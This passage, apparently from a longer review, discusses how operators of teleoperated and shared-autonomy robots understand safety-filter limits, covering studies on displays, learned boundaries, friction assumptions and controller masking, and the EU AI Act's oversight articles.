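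*TriPilot-FF* (2026) describes an interface that conveys obstacles through foot pedals, which is useful when the robot's load blocks its cameras. Fourteen operators completed 120 trials across three tasks. In the task with blocked cameras, their average score on NASA's workload questionnaire, where lower is better, was 30.7 with all the feedback, 58.7 without the pedal feedback, and 54.5 without the other force feedback. Operators found the work easier with the feedback and had fewer collisions. But removing either kind raised workload by a similar amount, so the questionnaire does not isolate what operators learned about obstacles from the pedals.

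A display can show the operator how close a machine is to a hazard. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a remotely operated robot that has to work one switch without touching the identical one beside it. The filter keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from the wrong switch. The operator's headset shows the selected target, the distance to the wrong switch as the filter models it, and whether the filter is acting. If the operator keeps pushing at the boundary, the intervention becomes hard to miss, because the arm returns to its starting position and waits for recalibration and a new command.

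The robot operated the target switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one. In a separate simulated task, operators completed nine of nine runs safely with the filter and five of nine without it. These figures show that the filter worked, but they don't measure what the operators understood from the headset. The robot builds its model once, from camera images taken before the arm moves. If the robot later shifted its feet, the displayed gap and the filter could be wrong by the same amount, and the operator would have to notice the error in the live camera picture.

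A related experiment isolates the effect of a display more clearly, although it did not involve a safety filter. In *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta, 2026), 17 people moved a box with two robot arms. Each arm behaved as if a spring joined it to a target that the operator moved by hand. To grip the box, the operator had to push the targets into it, but could not normally see how far in the targets were. The new display showed each target and a line connecting it to the arm. At the stiffness used, 200 newtons per metre, a 5-centimetre line meant a push of about 10 newtons.

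Participants lifted boxes 24 per cent faster with the display (p = 0.01) but slid them no faster (p = 0.94). The gain appeared only in lifting, where force mattered, which suggests that participants were using the information rather than just enjoying a better display. The line on the display shows the difference between the operator's command and what the machine did, so a similar line could show how much a safety filter changes a command.

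Other studies mainly report preferences. Nine of ten participants in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) would choose shared control of a walking robot for long periods. They saw the robot's predicted path on a screen only during shared control, so they may have liked either the help or the screen. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), ten participants preferred a version that conveyed the robot's intentions, and the two alternatives received one vote each.

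In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026), ten people controlled a simulated arm in virtual reality with six combinations of assistance and collision avoidance. Some preferred no help, while others preferred automatic guidance with a safety filter. Average ratings favoured the filtered guidance, but no two set-ups differed significantly. Participants answered questions about control, assistance and safety, but not about how close the arm could get to an obstacle before the filter acted.

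Operators may also want a reason for an intervention. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) found that people wanted explanations when a kitchen robot surprised them, and preferred short ones giving its intention and the relevant circumstances. For a filter, that might be "slowing for wall 2 metres ahead", which would also let the operator check the distance. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) found that users made significantly fewer corrections when shown which goal an assistive robot had inferred. Trust depended on whether the information suited the task, and more detail did not always help.

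Robotics researchers have tested people's knowledge by pausing a task to ask questions, the method described earlier for pilots. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) reports one such test, in which thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a simulated search and rescue, using either augmented reality or a mobile device with equivalent information. Augmented reality improved their perception of the robot's state, but not their higher-level understanding of the robot or their awareness of the surroundings. Similarly, an operator who can read a gap of 5 centimetres may be unable to predict when the filter will act.

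### When the boundary is learned from data

In the wall example, an engineer can tell the operator what h is. Many newer filters use a neural network that has learned to estimate which states are safe, and nobody can write its boundary as a short rule. Oh and colleagues trained theirs in the simulator for more than three weeks. The safety results were unsatisfactory when the filter searched all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's that the network rated as safe, so they restricted the search to mixtures of the driver's command and a learned safe one. This workaround partly determined the limit that drivers met.

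A learned boundary also depends on conditions that the operator may not know. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a filter for a car driven near the limit of its tyres' grip. The network takes the shape of the track and a friction coefficient μ as inputs, so the boundary moves with both. The basic physics shows why friction matters. A car at speed v needs at least

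d = v² / (2μg)

to stop. At 72 km/h, that is about 20 metres if μ is 1 and 41 metres if μ is 0.5. If the filter's friction value is too high, it treats states as recoverable when they are not. This resembles an aircraft protection whose thresholds ignore ice.

In simulation, the filter kept a car on 11 tracks that were not in its training, at friction values from 0.4 to 2. A real car also stayed within its corridor in every session. Sahin and colleagues still describe the learned boundary as uncertified, because these tests do not prove that the boundary is correct everywhere.

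The filter measures the margin from the car's centre of gravity to the track edge and does not allow for the car's width. If a car 1.8 metres wide is running parallel to the edge with a margin of 0.5 metres, its outer side is already 0.4 metres over the line. The engineers know this definition, but a driver who saw "0.5 m" on a display would probably assume that the whole car was inside the track.

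Some limits are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a learned filter that stops a remote operator from spilling an open bag of sweets. It blocks a sharp upward pull on the base of the bag but only slows a side-to-side movement. The operator can immediately understand the filter's purpose, but would struggle to say how fast it will let them pull.

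The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accepts its limit in ordinary words and follows it "to a meaningful extent". This makes the limit easier to state, but an operator may assume that the filter enforces exactly what they said. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) explains why it might not. Keeping a person safe can depend on distance, force, temperature and what the robot is carrying. Even stopping can be dangerous if the robot is holding a hot drink. The filter has to turn all of this into conditions it can check.

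An update can move the boundary without any visible change to the machine. If a manufacturer raised α from 0.5 to 1 per second in the wall example, the filter would start to slow a command of 2 metres per second at 2 metres from the wall instead of 4. An operator used to the old version might think the filter had failed, or brake too late because the filter had always started slowing the machine by then. The manufacturer can describe that change in one sentence, but retraining a neural network may move its boundary in some situations and not others, and the manufacturer may know only how the new version performed in tests.

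If the controller is learned too, the operator supervises both a controller and the filter that corrects it. The filter can then mask a bad controller, much as the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006 masked a failed engine. In simulations, Sahin and colleagues mistuned the controller so that the car would leave the track without the filter. With the filter, the car stayed on the track, so someone watching only its position would not have known the controller was faulty. The frequency and size of the filter's corrections would have revealed the fault.

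Learned robot controllers are still immature for industrial use. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, rated 324 of them against 149 criteria and found that even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. A safety filter on such a controller may prevent accidents, but it may also prevent the near misses that would have shown factory staff how unreliable the controller is.

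### What the EU AI Act requires operators to understand

The EU's 2024 AI Act makes operators' understanding a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. These people must also be able to monitor the system, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks.

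An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety rules, so the Act affects them mostly indirectly.

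The Act does not define a margin or specify which limitations an overseer must understand. The wall robot's manufacturer might write that the robot slows down near obstacles and that its map may contain errors. Both statements are true and useful, but an operator who read them would not know that the filter starts to act at 4 metres, that the map could be wrong by half a metre, or how hard the robot can still brake.

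Article 14 also does not require any test of whether overseers understand the system. A provider could reasonably argue that clear instructions and a training course are enough, but Beggiato and Krems found that drivers forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered. Technical standards could be more specific. For example, they could require a live display of how close the machine is to the point where the limiter acts, with a stated margin of error for that point. They could also require providers to check what overseers know.

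The instructions must also describe changes that the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed, and a substantial later modification requires a new assessment. But neither rule ensures that an operator who has learned where a filter acts will find out in time when an update changes this.
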